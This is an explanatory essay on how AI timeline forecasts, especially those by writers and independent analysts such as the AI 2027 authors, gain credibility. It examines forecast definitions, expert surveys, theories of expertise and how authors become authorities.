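# How AI timeline forecasts by non-specialist authors gain credibility

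## AI timeline forecasts and the people who make them

An AI timeline forecast gives a date, or a spread of probabilities over dates, for when artificial intelligence will reach a named milestone. The usual milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most or all human intellectual work, though forecasters define it differently. AI researchers, company heads and forecasting websites publish these forecasts, but some of the most widely read come from bloggers, philosophers, podcasters and independent analysts. One prominent example, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes month by month how AI could overtake the best human experts during 2027. Because there is no agreed arrival of AGI to check these dates against, readers who believe one are relying on something else, such as the author's reputation, the argument, or how often they have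 seen the date.

### What a forecast contains

A complete forecast has a milestone, probabilities attached to dates, and a condition. The AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded and which produced *AI 2027*, published such a forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November 2026. It predicts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". It also gives a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028.

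The forecasters define their own milestones because they want something more definite than "AGI". A Superhuman AI Researcher exists, roughly, once a company would rather fire all its human researchers and keep the AI than employ the world's best researchers without any AI. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an earlier milestone, the "Automated Coder", as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. A forecast for the Automated Coder is also a timeline forecast, but quoting it as a date for AGI misstates what was forecast.

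People quoting a forecast can easily leave out the condition "assuming no slowdown." A forecaster who thinks governments or companies may step in expects AI later than if nobody interfered, so without the condition he seems to expect it sooner than he does. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI news at length, also notes on thezvi that collective action to limit the pace of AI development would lengthen his timelines.

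### Median and mode

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are usually skewed toward later dates. AGI cannot arrive in the past, so the probability distribution is cut off at the present, and forecasters who admit they may have misjudged the whole matter need a long tail of later dates. The median, the date by which the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving, is then usually later than the mode, the single most likely date.

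Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave his own forecast in *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He puts the chance of AGI at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, so his median is 2034. He doesn't state a mode, but the spacing of these dates suggests roughly where it lies. The first 25 percentage points fall in 2026 and 2027, at more than 12 a year, compared with about 3.6 a year from 2028 to 2034 and 2.3 a year from 2035 to 2045. Unless his distribution has an unusual spike somewhere, his most likely year is well before 2034.

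Kokotajlo's curve shows the same thing with the mode stated. The philosopher Toby Ord described it in March 2026 in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay on planning under uncertainty. For AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, Kokotajlo's distribution peaked in 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. A journalist could have written, truthfully, that 2028 was Kokotajlo's most likely year and that he thought such AI would probably not exist by the end of it. (He has since moved to earlier dates.)

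### The same word for different events

Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and his median forecast for it is 2034. Ord's median of 2038 is for "transformative AI", by which he means AI that could take over the world if its goals diverged from ours and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Because the definitions differ, we can infer almost nothing from the four-year gap about whether the two men disagree. Alexander expects a delay between AI that *could* do 90% of those jobs and AI that actually does half of them, with even odds that it lasts less than ten years, so his forecast for AI doing half of all office work would be well after 2034.

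*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review for the research organisation RAND, drafted largely by language models and checked by the authors. It separates three stages that such forecasts mix up: a capability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it; people use it widely; and the economy or society measurably changes. Computer scientists tend to forecast when a capability will exist, while economists tend to forecast its effects. One person's "AGI by 2030" and another's "no major labour impact until 2045" could therefore both come true.

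The wording of a question alone can shift a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The dates below are all medians for milestones that people loosely call AGI.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, early 2026 | As good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | Forethought |
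| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | Learns on the job as easily as a human, for any white-collar work | 2032 | Forethought |
| Scott Alexander | Able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | Astral Codex Ten |
| Toby Ord | Able to take over the world if misaligned; doubling the rate of progress | 2038 | Forethought |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | 2045 | Forethought |
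| Surveyed AI researchers, 2023 | Every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 | Sarma and colleagues |
| The same researchers | Full automation of labour | 2116 | Sarma and colleagues |

Some of the spread is real disagreement. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different dates. But the dates alone don't show how large that disagreement is. People even disagree about whether AGI is still in the future. Ord mentions a February 2026 piece in *Nature* that argued current systems already qualify. He sets the bar a bit higher, but grants that the matter is debatable.

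### Four groups of forecasters

AI researchers mostly enter the discussion through surveys. Their median forecast of 2047 came from a poll of thousands of people who had presented work at the leading conferences, and was thirteen years earlier than the median from a similar poll in 2022. These respondents have firsthand knowledge of the technology, but few are professional forecasters, and their survey answers don't include arguments that a reader could check.

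Company leaders give the earliest dates. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues open *AI 2027* by noting that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. These leaders see systems the public has not seen, but they also have a product to finance. Sarma and colleagues warn against treating the companies' enormous spending as independent confirmation of their forecasts.

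Tournament forecasters answer questions with fixed rules and are scored on their accuracy. Those with the best records are called superforecasters, and their records come mostly from questions that resolve within about a year. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, the median forecast for the arrival of AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues consider the criteria used in that forecast easier to meet than many common definitions of AGI.

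The remaining forecasters, Alexander, Ord, Patel, Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project, are writers and independent analysts. They are influential partly because of where AI forecasts are published. Sarma and colleagues found that the forecasting literature appears mainly on research organisations' blogs, discussion forums and prediction platforms, with little of it in indexed journals, but that it still shapes expectations in industry and government. An official who wants a reasoned case for a date, with the assumptions laid out, will probably find it on a blog.

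These writers disagree. Mowshowitz gives a somewhat less than 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, which the AI Futures Project calls "likely". Ord told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that transformative AI could be more than a decade off, but also that he could not rule it out within nine months. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than *AI 2027* projected, and that the gap is widening. An account of why audiences believe writers about AI therefore has to include the writers who tell them to expect less.

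### *AI 2027* and the trouble with "non-specialist"

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. It is a scenario forecast, a prediction written as a dated story. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its programming and then its research, and within about a year has AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing against China and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down, changes its methods, and keeps its AI under control.

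The year in the title of *AI 2027* has caused much confusion. It was Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication his median had moved to 2028, but Lifland explained in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that the whole team still regarded 2027 as at or near the most likely year (the mode). In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the team later objected that newspapers had compared this old mode with newer medians, which exaggerates any move towards later dates. It also conceded that it had not made its old medians very prominent.

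A non-specialist author here means a forecaster whose reputation comes from writing or analysis rather than from research in building AI systems. Alexander fits this definition. His fellow authors credit him with rewriting their material in an engaging style. He says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project on dates, leaning towards Lifland's later numbers over Kokotajlo's earlier ones.

The other four fit the term "non-specialist" less well. Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that OpenAI hired Kokotajlo for its policy team about a year after he published a forecast of the years to 2026. Lifland has done technical research on making AI systems robust and ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative, so he is also a tournament forecaster. Larsen did safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Dean was finishing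 a computer science degree at Harvard. The term describes where such people's public standing comes from, but it is a poor guide to what they know, and most of this team are not amateurs.

### Where the forecasts circulate

Much of the argument over these dates takes place in two online communities. LessWrong is a public forum for long posts, and equally long comments, on reasoning, forecasting and the dangers of advanced AI. Readers there respond to forecasts with their own estimates. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* first placed their own medians between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's for each milestone, then looked more closely at the figures and reported being close to Lifland.

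The Effective Altruism Forum serves a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. AI timelines matter to these choices because a doctorate or a new organisation takes years to produce results. One reader commented on Ord's *Broad Timelines* there that hearing the argument as a talk may have sped up their thinking on a key life decision.

### Being believed, being competent, having been right

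Credibility is the degree to which an audience believes a forecaster, deservedly or not. Competence is the ability to know the relevant facts and turn them into sensible probabilities. A track record is the set of past predictions that somebody can check against what happened. In weather forecasting, the three closely match because when a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain, both the forecaster and the audience learn the next day whether it rained. After a year of these daily checks, the audience can identify most forecasters who lack competence.

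A forecaster of AGI gets one result, possibly decades later. Sarma and colleagues state the consequence flatly: nobody can judge forecasters by their accuracy on AGI, because it has not arrived. Even the passing of a named year settles little. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 25% chance by the end of 2027 and another gives it 5%. If nothing happens, the early forecaster had assigned that outcome 75% and the cautious one 95%. A reader who trusted them equally beforehand should now favour the cautious one by only about 56 to 44. (Had AGI arrived, the early forecaster would lead by 83 to 17.)

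Ord observes that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining, and he expects *AI 2027* to suffer for this when 2027 comes. An author can thus lose credibility over an outcome he had called more likely than not. Credibility can also exceed what the evidence supports. In an earlier forecast, from August 2021, Kokotajlo anticipated several developments, including American export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, and his admirers reasonably count that in his favour. But skill at foreseeing the next few years may not carry over to predicting the date of AGI. Sarma and colleagues caution that good calibration on short-term, well-specified questions does not guarantee good calibration on long-term, vague ones.

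Checking a forecast's interim predictions helps somewhat. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%. But the main prediction may never be cleanly tested. Lifland and colleagues predict a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and in the same post they urge the industry to pause or substantially slow its work. If the companies did so, the forecast's condition would not be met, and nobody would find out whether the date had been right.

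## Who counts as an expert on when advanced AI will arrive

Readers can't yet check AGI forecasts against the outcome, so they often look at the forecasters' qualifications when choosing between dates. AI researchers know how to build AI systems. Superforecasters have shown that they can put sensible probabilities on future events. Other people, including several of the writers in this debate, have spent years on the question of when advanced AI will arrive. Very few people have all three qualifications, and it isn't obvious which one matters most.

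### Building AI, forecasting, and studying the question

An AI researcher's knowledge is most useful for forecasting the next year or two. Someone who trains models knows which of their current weaknesses look fixable and which have resisted every attempt so far. But the date of AGI also depends on investment, chip supply, government policy and discoveries that nobody has made. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports the 2023 survey behind the 2047 median, describes its respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", who may know little about the non-technical influences on progress. The median respondent had also spent just five years in the area of AI they had worked in longest, so many probably knew their field only from a period of rapid growth.

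Researchers with similar technical knowledge also disagree with each other. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The interviewees agreed that AI might come to improve itself but disagreed about when, and the academics were more sceptical that explosive growth would follow. Company researchers may be less sceptical because they have seen unreleased systems. People who already expect explosive growth may also be more likely to join these companies, and 25 interviews are too few to tell whether either explanation is right.

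Superforecasters earned their title in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Each season lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023). At the end of each season, the organisers ranked the forecasters, and the top 2% became superforecasters. Few people could reach that rank by luck, so it is good evidence of skill at short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics. That skill may not carry over to forecasting AGI.

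People who have studied AI timelines for years know the arguments, the competing definitions and the earlier predictions that failed. But while the question stays open, they practise arguing about the answer without finding out whether they were right. They are also self-selected, since people who find AGI plausible are more likely to spend years on it. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three conferences in 2018. Those at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than those at two mainstream AI conferences. The attendees at the human-level AI conference may have known more about the subject, or they may have attended because they were already optimistic.

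*The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), by the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, distinguishes contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss it competently with the people who do it. This distinction helps describe the expertise the writers have. Collins acquired interactional expertise himself by spending years among gravitational-wave physicists. In a later test, he and a physicist answered technical questions in writing, and most of the physicists who judged the answers couldn't tell which were the sociologist's.

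A podcaster who interviews AI researchers, or a blogger who reads their papers closely, can acquire enough interactional expertise in machine learning to ask informed questions, notice a bad technical argument and report accurately what researchers believe. But this expertise only gives the writer access to what researchers know, and researchers don't know when AGI will arrive.

Contributory expertise is harder to identify. In machine learning it means being able to build better models, but in forecasting AGI it would mean being able to predict correctly when AGI will arrive, which nobody has demonstrated. Collins and Evans also describe "referred expertise", which someone acquires in one field and applies in another, as when a scientist who has managed one large project takes over a different one. AI researchers and superforecasters both rely on referred expertise when they name a year for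 AGI.

### Checking an expert without being one

Most readers lack even interactional expertise. The philosopher Alvin Goldman considered their position in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), where a novice faces two experts who disagree and can't judge the technical question himself. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice can still use:

- the arguments each expert gives, including replies to the other
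- agreement from further experts
- assessments by people qualified to judge experts, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Writers do well when judged by their arguments. A novice can notice whether one author answers the other's objections, even if he can't test a claim about how models improve with more training. Writers publish their reasoning at length and reply to critics in public, while most survey respondents give only numbers. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, is a partial exception. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the panel's experts and superforecasters wrote over 600,000 words explaining their forecasts in the first three surveys. Goldman warns, though, that whoever seems to win an exchange may just be better at debating,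 which is a serious worry with professional writers.

It is easy to find experts who agree with almost any side of this debate. Their agreement adds evidence only if they reached their views at least partly independently, which is doubtful when they all read the same few forecasts.

Credentials exist for AI research and for short-range forecasting, but no institution certifies people to predict when AGI will arrive, so other marks of standing take the place of credentials. Murphy and colleagues invited the people on *TIME* magazine's 2023 and 2024 lists of the 100 most influential people in AI, and twelve of them joined the panel. This suits the panel's purpose of recording the views of people whom policymakers would be inclined to consult, but influence is a poor guide to whose forecasts are right.

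Every group has interests that could bias its forecasts. Company heads need investors, writers gain readers by predicting a striking date, and organisations that warn about AI need people to see the matter as urgent. Academics have interests too. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers to name an occupation that would be among the last for machines to take over, the most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics, roughly the respondents' own line of work. These answers may reflect sober judgement, but professional pride could also explain them.

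Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. For example, a novice who can't calculate when an eclipse is due can still look up on the day and see whether the astronomer was right. AGI hasn't arrived yet, and the novice may not recognise it when it does. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's members when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists, under a detailed definition. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. (Superforecasters said 2047.) Asking the panel is a reasonable way to settle a vague question, but the panel then both makes the forecast and decides whether it has come true, so a novice who distrusts its forecast has to rely on its verdict too.

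### What practice can teach

Daniel Kahneman had studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein the skill of people such as firefighters. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two psychologists agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that recognisable cues are reliably linked to particular outcomes, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. A fire commander who has attended hundreds of house fires meets both conditions, but someone who predicts political events decades ahead meets neither.

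AI progress is partly regular. Sarma and colleagues count both the growth of computing power and scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, as genuine predictive signals. But particular abilities can appear suddenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, at which models improved sharply once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. Even perfectly smooth trends would not be enough to predict when AI will be able to do most jobs, because nobody has observed how much computing power, or what score on which test, corresponds to that ability.

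The feedback condition isn't met for AGI, because no forecaster has seen it arrive. It comes closer to being met for short-range forecasts, because people who predict what the next models will do find out within months whether they were right. LEAP's organisers are trying to supply such feedback. They ask some questions that resolve quickly, pay prizes for accuracy, and plan to let members see how their past forecasts compared with other people's.

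Kahneman and Klein warn that professionals can be skilled at some parts of their work and unskilled at others without noticing where their skill ends. A researcher with good intuitions about next year's models could easily assume that their intuitions about 2040 are also good. Both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions concern intuition, meaning judgements that come to mind without explicit reasoning. They are a good reason to discount anyone's gut feeling about AGI, whether the person is a blogger or the head of a laboratory, but not to reject a forecast that its author has set out in steps, because other people can check the steps.

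### How studies choose their experts

Anyone who surveys experts has to decide who qualifies for an invitation. AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, invites published authors. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected the names of people who published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. They found 18,459 working email addresses, offered $50 or an equivalent donation to charity, and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. They kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views about AI's future. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 and reported it in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

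A single paper was enough to qualify, so a doctoral student with one conference paper could take part, but writers such as Scott Alexander and Dwarkesh Patel, who publish elsewhere, could not. This rule selects only for contributory expertise in AI research.

Murphy and colleagues chose from a wider range of people for LEAP. They invited highly cited computer scientists and researchers with top-rated conference papers, leading economists, people who had worked on major AI models or at well-funded AI companies, and staff of institutions prominent in AI policy. Invitees could recommend others, who had to fit one of these categories or have enough academic citations. Of the 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys, 76 were computer scientists, 76 came from industry, 68 were economists and 119 were policy experts. The policy experts, the largest group, include staff of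 RAND and Epoch AI, the kind of analysts AI Impacts would mostly leave out.

A survey can also define experts as people who have studied the subject at length. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts who had at least two years' professional work on AI risk or at least three substantial publications. Only nine worked at frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. The study wasn't about timelines, but a timeline survey with the same rule would include very few of the people building the systems.

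The table below lists each survey's selection rules and forecast dates. The figures for the surveys by Müller and Bostrom and by Walsh come from a review of earlier work by Gruetzemacher and colleagues. The 2019 row comes from *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022). The surveys define human-level AI somewhat differently.

| Survey | Who took part | Responses | Median date |
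|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012 | Highly cited AI authors, a Greek AI association, attendees of three conferences | 170 | 2040 |
| Walsh, published 2018 | Authors at AI conferences | 200 | 2065 |
| Walsh, same survey | Robotics authors and fellows of an engineering institute | 101 | 2061 |
| Walsh, same survey | Online readers of an article about a poker-playing AI | 548 | 2039 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Authors at two AI conferences | 296 | 2060 |
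| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 1,714 on this question | 2047 |

Walsh's comparison is the most informative because all three groups took the same survey. His non-experts expected human-level AI to arrive more than twenty years earlier than his experts did. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, attendees of AGI conferences gave the earliest dates and supplied over 40% of the responses, so the combined median of 2040 depends a good deal on whom the organisers invited.

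Invitees also select themselves. Zhang and colleagues contacted 2,652 authors, but only 524 responded, and just 296 of those responses were usable, mainly because many respondents had skipped the forecasting questions. Respondents tended to have fewer publications or citations than non-respondents. In LEAP, 28% of respondents had ties to the effective altruism movement, compared with 14% of invitees. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for both imbalances, and the results barely changed. But reweighting can't recover the missing opinions if the laboratory staff who ignored the invitation had different views from those who accepted.

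LEAP also provides evidence that an expert's profession affects their forecast less than people assume. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts, and few of these were statistically significant. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, though they expected slightly less progress. The large gaps in the older surveys were between mainstream researchers and people with a particular interest in AGI, or between researchers and the public.

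### The same experts, asked differently

The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. Grace and colleagues used two versions of a question about when AI would outperform humans at every task. They gave some respondents fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and asked how many years it would take to reach each. They gave others fixed periods of 10, 20 and 40 years and asked how likely such AI was by the end of each. Counting from 2023, the 50% point came after 17 years (2040) with fixed probabilities and after 34 years (2057) with fixed periods. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally, which produced the much-quoted median of 2047. Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in 2019, when fixed probabilities produced timelines 57% shorter.

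The gap between 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations is stranger. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job. Yet the gap has exceeded sixty years in all three AI Impacts surveys from 2016 to 2023. Grace and colleagues suggest possible reasons. Respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the question about tasks. They also had to consider particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, before the question about all occupations, and this may have made full automation seem harder. Some may also have answered when employers would adopt the machines rather than when the machines would be feasible.

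Grace and colleagues treat these effects as evidence that the answers are inaccurate, and add that, as far as they know, their respondents have no unusual skill at forecasting. (Gruetzemacher and colleagues tried to measure such skill by including four questions about nearer milestones, such as self-driving cars.) Grace and colleagues also point out that the average of many poor guesses can still be fairly accurate. This works when people err in different directions and their errors cancel. But a question's wording pushes most people in the same direction, so surveying more people won't remove that error.

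### Drawing the line

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term "boundary-work" in a 1983 paper on how scientists separate science from other activities to win authority for it. In one of his cases, the Victorian physicist John Tyndall stressed that science was practical and rested on experiment when he was competing with the clergy, but that it was theoretical and sought knowledge for its own sake when he was competing with engineers. Both descriptions were fair, and each favored scientists over the group he was competing with.

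People also dispute who counts as an expert in the argument over AI timelines. A researcher can point out that a blogger has never trained a large model, and the blogger can reply that the researcher has never studied forecasting. When Grace and colleagues asked some of their survey respondents how far people's concerns about future risks from AI came from misunderstanding AI research, about 55% said to a large extent or almost entirely. Yet 58% of those asked in the same survey gave extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, at least a 5% chance, so many AI researchers evidently share concerns that other researchers attribute to misunderstanding.

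One early dispute was explicitly about whom to ask. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, objected in *MIT Technology Review* to the evidence the philosopher Nick Bostrom had used in writing about superintelligence, including his survey with Müller. Etzioni polled a more select group, the fellows of the main American AI association, and 80 of 193 replied. Of the 80, 67.5% thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away and 25% thought it would never come. Etzioni presented this as a rebuttal, but apart from the quarter who said never, the two groups' answers were compatible. More than 25 years from 2016 means after 2041, and Müller and Bostrom's respondents had expected human-level AI around 2040 and superintelligence within 30 years of that.

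Only poor evidence supports the critics' assumption that building AI enables people to predict when AGI will arrive. Researchers' answers shift by decades depending on how the question is worded, and researchers with the same training disagree. If a lack of hands-on experience disqualified a forecaster, it would also disqualify economists and superforecasters, and it would bar AI researchers from commenting on chip supply and regulation. The critics are right, though, that someone who has never tried to make AI methods work may not notice a weak technical premise, such as the idea that a method which works on programming will also work on other jobs. Writers' forecasts usually rest on such premises, so researchers should check them, and a critic who finds a faulty one should name it.

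Nobody has a record of forecasting AGI, as the writers reply, but that doesn't make everyone equally qualified. Before December 1967, no surgeon had transplanted a human heart from one person to another, yet a patient would have been right to prefer a heart surgeon to a medical journalist. Surgeons had practised on animals, performed related operations and seen the results. We don't know which related experience helps in forecasting AGI. It might be building models, winning forecasting tournaments or predicting the next few years of AI. Murphy and colleagues intend to study how accuracy on LEAP's short-term questions relates to people's long-term forecasts. Without a record, nobody, including these writers, can justify confidence in a narrow range of dates.

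Outsiders can still correct insiders on points anyone can check. Murphy and colleagues, who include professors at Princeton and Stanford, originally reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario of AI progress by 2030. The survey had asked what share of LEAP's members would choose that scenario in 2030 as the best description of events. Someone who expects 23% of the panel to choose it may be almost certain that most won't. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the wording, and the pseudonymous writer titotal explained the error in detail. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute then revised the report and its announcement.

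## How writing about AI's future turns an author into an authority

A writer can become an authority on AGI forecasting without formal credentials or anyone's approval. In one plausible account, an author publishes a long piece on a question that few people have written about, and others cite it because they have little else to cite. Interviewers and employers then notice the author, and the author's new position gives readers a reason to believe the next forecast.

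The careers of seven well-known authors partly fit this account. Their texts brought them citations and interviews, and interviewers present their positions as qualifications. The claim that writing got them those positions is weaker, because most already had good positions when they published.

### Yudkowsky and Bostrom

In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Most of the essays that made him known date from 2006 to 2009, and he published them on the blog *Overcoming Bias* and then on LessWrong, which he started. Academics took up some of his other work. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig discuss his proposals for designing safe AI in their standard university textbook, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew on his work in *Superintelligence* (2014).

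His writing clearly earned him citations, but he got his job by creating the institute himself. When the *New Yorker* quoted him in May 2023, it accurately identified him as a researcher there, but readers may have assumed that an employer had assessed his expertise.

Most of this recognition was for writing about whether AI is dangerous. Yudkowsky has mostly declined to give dates, and he has told other people to stop exchanging theirs. Readers infer his dates anyway from a bet he made and from stray remarks. Someone who trusts him on the danger can easily start trusting him on the timing too, though the two questions need different evidence.

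Bostrom had directed an Oxford research institute for nine years when *Superintelligence* came out. The book is mainly about what might happen once machines surpass human intelligence. Bostrom also reported the survey on timing he had conducted with Müller, and commented that the respondents had put too little probability on late dates. A reader could finish the book more worried about AI, but with no reason to expect it sooner than the surveyed experts did. By 2016 the book was prominent enough for Oren Etzioni to challenge it with his own poll of AI researchers.

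### Cotra's report and Karnofsky's essays

In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, circulated a long draft report on AI timelines. She estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI by comparing it with biological quantities such as the computation in a human brain, so the report is known as "biological anchors". In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra later gave the report's median as roughly 2050 and wrote that she now expected transformative AI considerably sooner.

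Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, explained Cotra's report in plain language in a series of blog essays in 2021. He relied on it for his own forecast, which gave transformative AI about a 50% chance by 2060. He acknowledged that no field of experts studied the question. That helps explain why the report became so important, because anyone who wanted a detailed quantitative estimate had few to choose from.

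*Timelines to Transformative AI*, a later survey of published forecasts, examines two quantitative models in detail, including Cotra's. Kokotajlo told the editor Clara Collier that he had been looking at Cotra's work, among other things, when he extrapolated the growth of AI models for his 2021 forecast. Collier (2026) went through that forecast with him year by year in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

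Cotra wrote the report as part of her job, and Karnofsky helped run the organisation that employed her, so neither owed their job to the report. Karnofsky's essays brought it to many more readers, but they were not an independent check on it.

### Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo comes closest to the full sequence. He published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story of AI progress, in August 2021. OpenAI hired him in 2022. He resigned in 2024, founded the AI Futures Project that autumn, and published *AI 2027* with his co-authors the following spring.

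Alexander implies on Astral Codex Ten that the post led to the job. He describes how well the predictions turned out, says he "wasn't the only one who noticed", and then reports the hiring. But in 2022 it was too early for most of the predictions to have come true, so if the post helped, someone at OpenAI must have been impressed by its reasoning rather than its accuracy. OpenAI might also have hired Kokotajlo without the post, since he had already left a doctorate in philosophy to work on AI forecasting, first at AI Impacts and then at another research group. Neither Kokotajlo nor OpenAI seems to have explained the decision publicly.

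He also gained standing outside his writing. According to TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo*, a short profile, he made headlines when he left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, risking about $2 million in equity. In *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, a podcast interview for the launch of *AI 2027*, Alexander told Patel that he took this as a strong sign of "honesty and competence". Kokotajlo said in the same interview that his timelines were one of his reasons, since extra money wouldn't matter much if superintelligence was going to transform the world by the end of the decade. He added that he already had plenty. The refusal is good evidence of his honesty but little evidence of his competence as a forecaster, because people can make real sacrifices for a forecast that turns out to be wrong.

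Kokotajlo and others present his positions as qualifications, which is the easiest part of this process to document. Kokotajlo and colleagues list "experience at OpenAI" and earlier forecasting successes among what informed *AI 2027*. Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, introduced him by mentioning the scenario, its roughly one million early visitors and his work at OpenAI. Kevin Frazier, on a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, called him a former OpenAI researcher and the executive director of the AI Futures Project.

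Listeners might not guess from Frazier's introduction that Kokotajlo had worked on governance rather than on building models, or that he had founded the organisation he directs. But during his two years at OpenAI he could find out what the company's researchers expected, which most writers can't do.

### Aschenbrenner and Patel

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, after he had worked on safety research there for less than a year. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays arguing that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. He then started an investment fund with the same name. The fund is a clear example of an author gaining a position after publishing a forecast, though investors may have valued his contacts and his time at OpenAI as much as his essays.

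Patel thinks that *Situational Awareness* succeeded almost entirely on merit. He told Alexander that the slow growth of a fan base is "fake", because Aschenbrenner had not built one up and everyone who mattered read him right away. Alexander disagreed. His blog's statistics showed a steady rise over about three years, with perhaps 1% of the people who read a popular post becoming regular readers. He also suspected that publicity had contributed to Aschenbrenner's success, as it would to that of *AI 2027*. Both men were reasoning from successes and could not count the long, careful essays on AI that nobody read, so we can't tell how often quality is enough.

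Patel became an authority by interviewing many of the leading figures in AI on the podcast he started in 2020 as a computer science student. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, published in June 2025, Patel (2025) gave his own view that AI's inability to learn on the job would hold it back for some years. Another newsletter reposted the essay with the comment that "few people have more clarity on AI", and pointed to his interviews with the field's foremost thinkers. Patel opens the version on the website of the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) by noting that some guests think AGI is 2 years away and others 20. His guests had evidently not settled the question for him, so he offered his own judgement, formed after talking to them.

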